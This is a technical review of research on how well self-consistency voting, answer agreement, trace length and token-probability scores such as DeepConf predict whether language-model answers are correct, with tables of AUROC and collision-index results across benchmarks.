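C is the chance that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong and five of those six give the same answer. Then C is (5 × 4 + 1 × 0)/(6 × 5) = 20/30, or 0.667. It would be 1 if all six answers matched and 0 if all six differed. The formula uses only the final answers of the wrong samples, so two traces with different mistakes still count as a collision if they end in the same wrong answer.

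In all ten comparisons, the index was higher with reasoning on. The last two columns of the table give the share of problems where fewer than half of the usable samples were correct.

| Benchmark | Model size | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
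| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

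The median increase was 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten showing an increase would be about one in a thousand. They are not fully independent, because they come from two models on the same five benchmarks. Four of the ten confidence intervals include zero, so the evidence comes more from the consistent direction of the results than from any single comparison.

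Wrong answers were strongly clustered even with reasoning off. The index would be about 0.33 if a model spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options of a GPQA question, and 0.11 for the nine wrong options of an MMLU-Pro question. The measured values without reasoning were 0.59 to 0.65. The hypothesis that mistakes scatter holds much better for AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

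The index could be higher with reasoning because the two modes fail on different problems. It is defined only for problems with at least two wrong samples, and on MATH-500 the 8B model had 117 such problems with reasoning off but 25 with it on. Those 25 are presumably harder, and hard problems might produce repeated errors in either mode. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong samples. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine cases, with a median increase of 0.124. The comparison excluded AMC at 32B because only seven problems qualified. The matched sets are small, with between 12 and 28 problems for the mathematics benchmarks, but the results make the difference in problems an unlikely explanation.

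Althoubi also counted distinct answers. On MATH-500 the 8B model produced 339 with reasoning and 522 without. This count is weaker evidence than the index, because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors are just as scattered.

The check on other models was consistent with the main result. Before running the analysis, Althoubi predicted that every reasoning model would score above 0.45 on MATH-500 and every non-reasoning model below it, and all eight models matched the prediction. On each multiple-choice benchmark, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of the 16 possible pairings with a non-reasoning model.

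Concentrated errors ought to make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which they can matter. When most samples are correct, the vote is right however the errors fall. The spread of errors can decide the outcome only on problems where fewer than half of the samples are correct, and with reasoning on, this group was smaller in all ten comparisons. On average it fell from 36.9% of problems to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. (The group includes problems with no correct samples, which no vote can rescue.)

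The two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. Going from one sample to eight on MATH-500 removed 25% of the errors for both the four reasoning models and the other four. On problems where some samples but fewer than half were correct, the vote was correct 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. Concentrated errors would produce a difference in this direction, but with a p-value of 0.10 it could easily be due to chance.

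Agreement was a slightly worse guide to correctness with reasoning on. These are its AUROC values for the two Qwen3 models:

| Model size | Problems | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| 8B | Other four benchmarks | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| 32B | MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| 32B | Other four benchmarks | 0.830 | 0.893 |

The differences are small and uneven. For the 8B model, the two modes were almost level on GPQA, at 0.742 with reasoning and 0.735 without, but the gap on MMLU-Pro was large, at 0.723 with reasoning and 0.852 without. No single benchmark gave a clear separation, and across all eight models the reasoning group was very slightly ahead. Pooling the benchmarks may also favour the mode without reasoning. Accuracy in that mode was about 20% on AIME and over 75% on MMLU-Pro, so a confidence score could have a high AUROC partly because it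 differs between benchmarks.

### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement on a larger scale with OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, which are older models from 2025 without reasoning training. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants each drew 50 samples per question on a share of GPQA Diamond and a set of AIME problems, producing 5,300 sets, or 265,000 samples.

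Ding measured the Spearman correlation between the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer and whether that answer was correct. A Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation Ding measured was positive for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA.

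The largest model, gpt-4.1, had the lowest correlation on GPQA. In 77% of its GPQA entries, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those entries. Its most common answer was wrong in about 52% of all entries, so high agreement reduced the expected error rate by only about four percentage points. On the same questions, gpt-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of entries and was wrong in 36% of those.

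The course did not record which snapshot of each model the participants used, and providers can change a model without renaming it. Participants also wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Ding later repeated the comparison with recorded snapshots, one fixed prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Answers from gpt-4.1 again agreed with each other more than answers from mini did, 89% compared with 82% on average, although both models were right on 48% of the questions. The repeat was too small to confirm that agreement is less informative for the larger model.

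Another part of the audit prompted gpt-4.1-mini either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. On GPQA, step-by-step prompts cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Most of this drop may reflect better overall accuracy, because the rise in the correlation, from 0.26 to 0.38, was borderline significant. Neither this result nor the Qwen3 experiment suggests that reasoning greatly affects how well agreement ranks answers.

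On multiple-choice questions, samples can also agree on a letter because of its position. To test this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, with each letter correct for 12 of them, and put the options in two new random orders. The most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of questions with mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of its text. Some of the agreement on these questions therefore came from the order of the options.

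Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. A bias against D does not readily explain the drop, because the orders differed only by chance in how often D was the correct answer. With 48 questions the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be partly noise.

Ding also ran an exploratory check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. These models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer, and Ding could not control the temperature in this setup.

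| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement that were wrong | Correlation of agreement with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 0.44 |

Opus, the largest model, was the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions. Its most common answer was right on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Sonnet, a gap of about two questions. This resembles the pattern for gpt-4.1, but the samples are too few to establish that agreement is generally less informative for larger models.

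### Votes that lower accuracy

When the most common answer is wrong, voting does worse than a single sample. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond for two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. With 64 samples per question, a majority vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna fixed the prediction in advance, and it held on 151 questions set aside for the test.

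Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. An average can rise even when more questions get worse than better, if the gains are larger than the losses. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and favours one wrong answer, voting lowers its accuracy on that question to about zero. If it answers another question correctly 40% of the time and its errors are scattered, voting raises its accuracy to about 100%. With two questions of the first kind and one of the second, voting lowers accuracy on two of the three but raises the average.

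The rates for these two models largely reflect how hard the benchmark was for them. Qwen's vote chose a wrong answer on about 63% of questions, and voting hurts on each of those unless a single sample had no chance of being right. This kind of harm would be much rarer on easier questions.

Bahuguna's results also show that agreement can be a weak sign of correctness near the limit of a model's ability. The table shows how often the winning answer was correct, grouped by its share of the vote.

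| Share of samples for the winner | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing among four options, and agreement among its answers had no visible relation to accuracy. For Qwen, only the group with the highest agreement was noticeably more accurate, and nearly half of the answers in that group were still wrong. Using agreement to decide which questions to put to a vote did not help either model.

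Bahuguna could not run the same test on reasoning models within the available budget and did not explain why agreement failed. Althoubi proposes that agreement fails because reasoning concentrates errors. This cannot explain Bahuguna's data, since neither model had been trained to reason in this way. The Qwen3 comparison suggests that reasoning would make harmful votes less frequent, because it reduced the share of GPQA questions with mostly wrong answers from 47.0% to 33.9% at 8B.

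### The source of wrong agreement

A simpler explanation for agreement on wrong answers is that a model has a fixed preference for one wrong answer to a given question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences are enough to explain the amount of agreement.

They began with Ding's data, in which several participants had often sampled the same question. For each set of 50 samples whose most common answer was wrong, they used the other sets for that question to estimate how often the model was right and how its wrong answers were distributed. They then simulated sets of 50 independent answers from those estimates, kept the sets in which a wrong answer was the most common, and compared their average agreement with the agreement in the real set. If the ratio of the two is 1, a fixed preference accounts for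 all the agreement.

For the gpt-4.1 models the ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. The team then collected new data from five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, with one prompt and four sets of 32 samples per question. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The team traced the small excess over 1 to the noise in estimating a preference from only three other sets.

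Sampling theory predicts a ratio near 1 for the open-weight models. Separate samples from one model with one prompt and fixed settings are independent draws from the same distribution, so a simulation of independent draws should reproduce them. The gpt-4.1 ratios are probably lower because each set came from a participant with a different prompt, and a different prompt can change which wrong answer the model gives most often. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let that answer vary between sets in the simulation, simulated agreement on AIME exceeded real agreement. They caution that the model family and the sampling method changed together, so their data cannot separate the two effects.

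On this account, agreement on a wrong answer is the model error in Zhou and colleagues' decomposition, and drawing more samples does not reduce that error. Why a model comes to produce a particular wrong answer most often is still an open question.

### Other wordings and other models

If preferences depend on the prompt, changing the prompt might expose errors that repeated sampling misses. The gpt-4.1-mini data give some support for this. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of sample sets that different participants had collected for the same question, and the most common answer differed in 40% of pairs on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one GPQA set agreed, the other set had a different most common answer 17% of the time.

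Newer models seem more stable, including when they are wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exam questions and numerical problems about company reports. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, translating or reordering the options, and made three versions of each alteration. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of all wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

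In the same data, consistency looks much better when error rates are compared. The counts imply an error rate of 5.8% among answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 and 33.7% among the rest. Most errors were still in the high-consistency group, as expected given that it contained almost 90% of all answers. Keeping only that group would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% but let through most of the errors.

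Comparing a model's answers with those of a different model can also help reveal a stable wrong preference. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's activations to a probe improved its detection of such errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own answers agreed, other models disagreed with them more often if those answers were wrong.

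Other results show that models share many of their errors. Ding found that gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 GPQA questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova counted 159 questions on which both of their models were consistently wrong, compared with about 45 expected if the models failed independently. Part of that excess must come from difficulty, because both models are more likely to get hard questions wrong even if they have nothing else in common.

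These findings are compatible because the 9.6% figure includes questions that the second, larger model answered correctly, whereas Ding's figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options. A second model can therefore catch many errors that repeated sampling misses, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

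### How informative agreement remains

Several studies that document these failures also found agreement to be among the best signals available. Across Althoubi's eight models, agreement's AUROC over all five benchmarks ranged from 0.845 to 0.898, the highest of any single signal compared. A classifier that combined agreement with five other signals improved AUROC by 0.012 on average, but brought no improvement on the four benchmarks it had not been trained on. In Ding's smaller comparison on GPQA, agreement also had the highest correlation with correctness, though its margin over stated confidence was well within the noise.

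Agreement also helped predict correctness for the gpt-4.1 models. Zhang, Tang and colleagues looked at roughly the fifth of runs with the highest agreement for each model, prompt and benchmark. The winning answer was correct in 42% to 83% of these runs, which is 1.2 to 3.6 times the accuracy of a single sample. For gpt-4.1 itself, AUROC was 0.74 on AIME and 0.61 on GPQA. Both smaller versions also had a higher AUROC on AIME than on GPQA.

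Part of the weakness on multiple-choice questions comes from lucky guesses, which no score based on the model's own output can tell from unlucky ones. Althoubi estimated how much this matters with a simple model in which a system either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, the share of questions it knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is

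$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

The first term covers correct answers that were not guesses, which a perfect score would always rank above wrong answers. The second covers lucky guesses, which it would rank above wrong answers half the time. Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, so K is 0.181 and the limit is about 0.735. Its measured AUROC of 0.605 is poor, but less so when compared with this limit than with 1.

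When reasoning models answer open-ended mathematics questions, their samples often disagree in cases where the majority vote is wrong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 samples per question from each of three open-weight reasoning models on 150 competition questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. They then drew eight more samples from the same model. When the original vote was wrong, the most common outcome was that no answer appeared in five or more of the eight new samples, so low agreement would have flagged many of these errors. But the new samples rarely supplied a correction, and seven or more of them never agreed on an answer different from the vote. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 original samples contained the correct answer.

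## Controlled experiments on token probabilities and trace length

Agreement requires many traces per question, so a score computed from the token probabilities of a single trace would take much less compute. The main obstacle is length, because a trace's total probability shrinks with every token. At an average token probability of 0.95, it is near 10⁻⁴⁵ after 2,000 tokens and near 10⁻⁸⁹ after 4,000. Longer traces also tend to end in wrong answers more often. A likelihood score can therefore predict errors fairly well while measuring little except length, which can be counted without token probabilities.

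### Length bias after averaging

Averaging the log-probability over the tokens corrects for length only if the typical token probability does not change with length. Suppose the first 500 tokens of every trace have an average log-probability of −0.10 and all later tokens average −0.05, because the earlier text makes the later text easier to predict. The mean is then −0.075 for a 1,000-token trace and −0.056 for a 4,000-token trace, so the longer trace gets the higher averaged score.

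In work on cascades, which pass difficult questions from a small model to a larger one, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that simply dividing by length can overcorrect and penalise short outputs too heavily. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, using three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 2,000 examples from each of several datasets for translation, summarisation and grade-school maths, and fitted a straight line to uncertainty against output length. For Llama 3.1 8B translating German into English, the slope was 0.445 for sequence likelihood, −0.076 for perplexity and −0.113 for mean token entropy (in normalised units). Averaging over tokens therefore removed most of the length bias but left a smaller bias in the opposite direction.

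Translation quality barely depended on length, so any rise or fall in estimated confidence with length was an error. On GSM8K maths problems, longer solutions were wrong more often, yet perplexity and mean entropy indicated more confidence in them.

Vashurin and colleagues correct a score by subtracting the value that the fitted line predicts for an output of that length. Where quality depends on length, they fit a second line to labelled examples and add that part of the trend back. On GSM8K, the correction improved the ranking performance of perplexity by 0.09 and mean entropy by 0.08, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. It did not help sequence likelihood, probably because that score's bias already ran in the same direction as the errors. These outputs were far shorter than the traces of reasoning models, and Vashurin and colleagues caution that a straight line may fit multi-step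 reasoning badly.

### Length bias in the grading

Labels that depend on length can also distort an evaluation. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of short and long answers, and half of each are right. Length then has a true AUROC of 0.5 for predicting correctness. If the grader measures word overlap with a short reference answer and marks every long answer wrong, all the answers labelled correct are short, while two-thirds of those labelled incorrect are long. A score that only ranks short answers above long ones then has an apparent AUROC of 0.83.

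Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that this happens whenever a grader's errors correlate with the confidence score. Random errors are less harmful because they pull every method towards 0.5 without favouring any. They also compared seven graders on four models, four question-answering datasets and eight confidence methods. Output length did about as well as established methods under graders that used word overlap or text similarity. It came last under language-model graders, which agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues suggest that such a bias may have inflated the ranking of sequence likelihood in the 2023 LM-Polygraph study.

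Most experiments on reasoning traces grade a number or an option letter against a reference, so trace length does not directly affect the grade. Length can still be correlated with the grade when a trace reaches the token limit without an answer, because such traces are the longest and usually count as wrong. The same can happen when the grader cannot match a response to any option. Althoubi found that these unmatched responses were longer than the others for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, with a correlation of 0.475, which makes length look like a better predictor for that model than it is.

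### DeepConf's scores

A mean over thousands of tokens can hide a short stretch in which the model was unsure. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, designed a family of scores, known as DeepConf, to find such stretches. They start from the k most likely tokens at position i, with probabilities P_i(1) to P_i(k), and define token confidence as

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

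A higher value means more confidence, despite the minus sign. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other candidates have tiny probabilities, whose very negative logarithms dominate the average. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a token confidence of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. Like entropy, token confidence does not depend on which token the program samples.

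Group confidence smooths these values. For each position, it is the mean token confidence over a window G_i of preceding tokens, usually 2,048 of them:

$$C_{G_i} = \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{t \in G_i} C_t$$

The windows overlap, and each new token moves the window forward by one place. Four scores then summarise the whole trace:

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Average trace confidence | Mean token confidence over all tokens |
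| Lowest group confidence | The smallest group confidence in the trace |
| Bottom 10% group confidence | Mean of the lowest tenth of the group confidences |
| Tail confidence | Mean token confidence over the last 2,048 tokens |

Average trace confidence comes from earlier work, and Fu and colleagues added the other three. They chose the lowest-confidence groups because they had seen confidence drop sharply around repeated words such as "wait" and "however". They chose the tail because long reasoning often gets worse towards the end. None of the scores is a probability, so a developer has to map them to the range 0 to 1 before measuring calibration.

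Fu and colleagues plot scores for 4,096 traces on each of 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. The scores of correct and incorrect traces overlapped less with the bottom 10% and tail measures than with the plain average. But the plots seem to combine all 30 problems, so part of the separation could come from hard problems having both longer traces and lower confidence. They mainly use the scores to weight or discard votes, and they report higher accuracy on several competition sets. They label each trace only by whether its final answer is correct, so the experiments do not show whether a low-confidence stretch contains a faulty inference.

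### Trace length and forking tokens

If longer traces are wrong more often, a confidence score should at least predict correctness better than a token count does. Devic and colleagues ranked answers from the shortest trace to the longest on ten datasets, most of them knowledge questions, using six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5. For each model, the average AUROC of trace length was within 0.03 of that of stated confidence.

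For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, trace length scored an average of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.810 on TriviaQA. Sequence likelihood, which uses every token probability in the trace, averaged 0.744, less than 0.02 higher.

Length was a weaker signal in the Qwen2.5 models before reasoning training, and Devic and colleagues looked for the cause. One possible cause was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that divides the feedback on each response by the response's length. A long wrong answer then receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the effect does not depend on the division,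 although both gains were small.

Difficulty might also explain why length predicts correctness, since hard problems need more steps and cause more errors. On 10,000 maths problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty, length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. Problems with the same rating can still differ a good deal in difficulty, so this is a weaker control than comparing traces for a single problem.

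Devic and colleagues favour an explanation based on forking tokens, words such as "maybe" that tend to appear where the next-token distribution has high entropy. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting occurrences of the 50 highest-entropy tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738. Counting a single token, most often "maybe", gave 0.724, although the team picked the best token for each dataset after seeing the results. When they added tokens to the count one at a time, in order of entropy, the AUROC rose until it matched that of trace length.

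Across datasets, the median rank correlation between the number of forking tokens and trace length was above 0.8. The two are almost the same measurement, and a correlation cannot establish whether moments of doubt make traces longer or longer traces contain more of every common word.

### DeepConf compared with length

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether DeepConf's scores add any information about correctness beyond trace length. The study used 8,000 traces from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. To remove the effect of problem difficulty, Mallappa computed AUROC separately for each problem that had both correct and incorrect answers, then averaged the results. The study excluded traces that reached the 8,192-token limit, so that merely detecting these traces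 could not raise a score's AUROC.

To control for trace length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length. Mallappa then fitted one line to predict the centered score from the centered log length and computed the AUROC of the residuals.

| Ranking | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
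| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Trace length clearly outperformed the lowest-group score on MATH-500 and matched it on GSM8K. With length controlled for, the score was at chance on both benchmarks. Shorter windows helped on MATH-500, where an average weighted towards roughly the most recent 256 tokens reached 0.684, but no window or filter outperformed length on either benchmark.

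A score with a low AUROC after this correction can still be useful. If a model writes more when it is close to failing, a score that tracks length still helps predict failure. The correction tests only whether the score is more informative than a token count, and in these data it was not.

This happens because the score uses the minimum over windows, which tends to be lower when a longer trace contains more of them. If token confidences were independent, this would hardly matter, because averaging 2,048 of them shrinks their random variation by a factor of about 45. But token confidence drifts slowly, staying somewhat high or low for long stretches, and a moving average preserves these drifts, so a longer trace has more chances to include a low stretch.

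Mallappa tested this explanation within single traces of at least 6,144 tokens, which rules out differences between traces. The lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 on MATH-500 and 0.40 on GSM8K as the portion scored grew from the first 2,048 tokens to the first 6,144. Shuffling the token confidences within each trace, which keeps every value but removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. Mallappa also made artificial copies that kept the strength of the slow and fast fluctuations but scrambled where they occurred. In these copies the score fell by 1.10 on MATH-500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, more than in the real traces. Ordinary drift can therefore produce a low minimum in a long trace even when the reasoning doesn't break down.

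This mechanism does not apply to tail confidence, which averages the same number of tokens in every long trace. Even so, no confidence score in the audit did better than length. The mechanism also has no effect on traces shorter than 2,048 tokens, which have only one window, so their score is their mean confidence. These shorter traces made up 44% of the answered traces on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K.

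The audit found a weak signal that length does not explain. Confidence fluctuated slightly more from one token to the next in incorrect traces. After controlling for length, a score based on this fluctuation had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks, but the interval for GSM8K included 0.5, and combining the score with length did not improve the ranking over length alone.

The most serious limitation is that all the traces came from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues tested models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, mostly on harder competition problems, where traces are longer and their length may relate to correctness differently. Only 31 problems on MATH-500 had both correct and incorrect answers, and the interval for the length-removed score there runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so a modest real signal is still possible. Mallappa therefore does not conclude that confidence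 filtering fails for large models. The shuffling result should hold wherever token confidence drifts slowly, but it is unknown how much of the score it explains in a larger model.

### Answer format and hedging words

Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same weights, also gives evidence about where the length signal comes from. On MATH-500, output length had an AUROC of 0.868 with reasoning and 0.838 without for the 8B model, and 0.865 and 0.854 for the 32B model. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC of all eight models, 0.929. Across the eight models, the average was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, contrary to Althoubi's written prediction that length would be more informative with reasoning.

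The type of question mattered much more. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi's explanation is that maths solutions vary widely in length with the difficulty of the problem, whereas answers to knowledge questions vary less.

This seems to contradict the claim by Devic and colleagues that the signal appears only after reasoning training. Both results could hold if the signal requires text whose length varies with difficulty. Any model that writes out a maths solution produces such text, but on a trivia question a model may do so only after it has learned to reason at length. Results on TriviaQA, which has open-ended answers, fit this explanation, as length had an AUROC of 0.538 for Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning and 0.643 or 0.683 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. Answer format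 explains much of the difference between the two studies, but training probably still matters for questions that do not require written working.

The values near 0.9 also come from comparing answers to different problems. They mostly reflect that hard problems get long answers, which helps a user decide which problems to check but not which of two traces to believe. Mallappa's 0.715 for traces of the same MATH-500 problem better indicates how useful length is for choosing between traces, although it comes from a different model. Length also transferred poorly to the other four benchmarks, where its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower than on MATH-500 for all eight models.

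Althoubi also tested whether hedging words predict errors independently of trace length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a count of expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a rank-based correction for length. This supports the view that hedge counts, and probably counts of forking tokens too, predict errors mainly because long traces contain more of them.

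However, the correction can go wrong. For Gemma-3-12B, the same procedure took the hedge count from 0.467, close to chance, to 0.148. Reversing the ranking would give 0.852, close to the 0.893 that length achieved for this model. This may be because many of the model's answers contain no hedging words. Their counts then tie, and subtracting even a small multiple of length ranks them in reverse order of length. Traces from a reasoning model have few such ties, so the figure for Qwen3-8B is more trustworthy, but a corrected value below 0.5 is not evidence that hedging is a good sign.

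The number of hedging words per token may still be a weak signal of whether a trace is correct. Althoubi reports an AUROC of 0.611 for this density, compared with 0.815 for the raw count. In Mallappa's data, incorrect traces on MATH-500 had 6.7 such words per thousand tokens and correct traces had 5.8, with a similar gap on GSM8K. Token confidence dropped sharply at each of these words and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in correct and incorrect traces, so a single "wait" is of little use for telling them apart.

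### The probability of the answer itself

Scoring only the tokens of the final answer removes the effect of trace length, but the trace has usually determined the answer by then. In Bahuguna's voting tests, for example, even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen answer led its rival by a median log-probability margin of 20.52, which makes it roughly 800 million times as probable. The margin was no larger in samples that agreed with the majority.

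Althoubi found that a higher answer probability can count for or against an answer's correctness, depending on whether reasoning is on. The study used a linear classifier to predict correctness from six standardised signals, including agreement and length. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier's weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, even though it was the same model in both modes. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 and −0.379.

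The weight was negative for all four reasoning models and positive for three of the other four. Althoubi suggests that once a trace has committed to an answer, the probability reflects how firm that commitment is, and that firm commitment is a bad sign among problems the model gets wrong.

A negative weight on answer probability in such a classifier does not establish that high-probability answers are more often wrong when that signal is considered alone, because the weight measures only what answer probability adds to the other five signals. The weights are also small compared with those for agreement, which were about 1 to 2, and they come from one fit per model without confidence intervals. A developer should therefore check the direction of this signal for each model and mode before using it.

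Entropy at the answer tokens was just as unstable. Its AUROC for Olmo-3-Think-32B was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. A rule tuned on AIME would have ranked incorrect MATH-500 answers above correct ones more often than not.

### Counting divergent tokens

Several newer methods try to get more out of a trace than its length or average probability. Li and colleagues count the positions where two models make very different predictions. They started from an existing method that multiplies the probabilities of the tokens most closely linked to the answer, according to the model's attention weights. When they replaced all these probabilities with the same constant, calibration generally improved. The resulting score depends only on how many tokens the method selects, so the original score's usefulness did not come from the specific probabilities.

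They then looked for a better set of tokens to count, and chose those where the next-token distributions of the original model and a second one, P and Q, have a high Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(P) - \frac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

H is entropy. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. A token counts as divergent if its divergence is above a threshold, which the team set between 0.50 and 0.85 depending on the model family. Confidence starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each divergent token until it reaches 0.05, so a trace with three divergent tokens gets 0.68. Another version raises the trace's mean token probability to a power equal to the number of divergent tokens plus four.

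On four sets of maths problems and eight models, the simple count had an average ECE of 13.0%, while three scores based on the whole sequence had averages between 32.7% and 42.4%. These figures should be interpreted carefully because Li and colleagues measured ECE on samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, where a constant score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. The ECE of 42.4% implies that the mean token probability averaged about 0.92, and almost any rule that lowered scores towards 0.5 would have reduced this ECE.

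AUROC is the more informative result here because balancing the sample does not distort it. It was 0.753 for the count alone and 0.808 for the version that includes mean token probability, compared with 0.727 to 0.738 for the whole-sequence scores.

The main experiments need a length baseline but do not include one. The method counts divergent tokens without dividing by trace length, so longer traces have more chances to accumulate them. The scores it outperformed are averages, which retain little information about length, so some or all of the improvement could come from using that information. The AUROC also compares traces from different problems, and harder problems are likely to produce both more disagreement between models and more errors.

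### Recurrent Confidence Chain

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, object to treating a trace as one flat list of probabilities, because a confident ending can then mask serious doubt early on. Their method divides the trace into steps and compares the tokens of each step with those of the step before, using the same kind of similarity calculation as a Transformer's attention. It discards links below a threshold of 0.5 and averages the probabilities of the tokens that remain, which gives a confidence q_i for step i. A running score then combines the new step with the history:

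$$p_i = \delta q_i + (1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

The score after the last step is the confidence in the answer. With δ = 0.5 and step confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.825. The low first value still lowers the result, but its influence shrinks with every step. At δ = 0.4, the first of 30 steps has a weight of less than one in a million. For long traces, the method effectively averages the last few steps. This protects the score from the direct effect of length but also discards the early low confidence that the method was meant to preserve.

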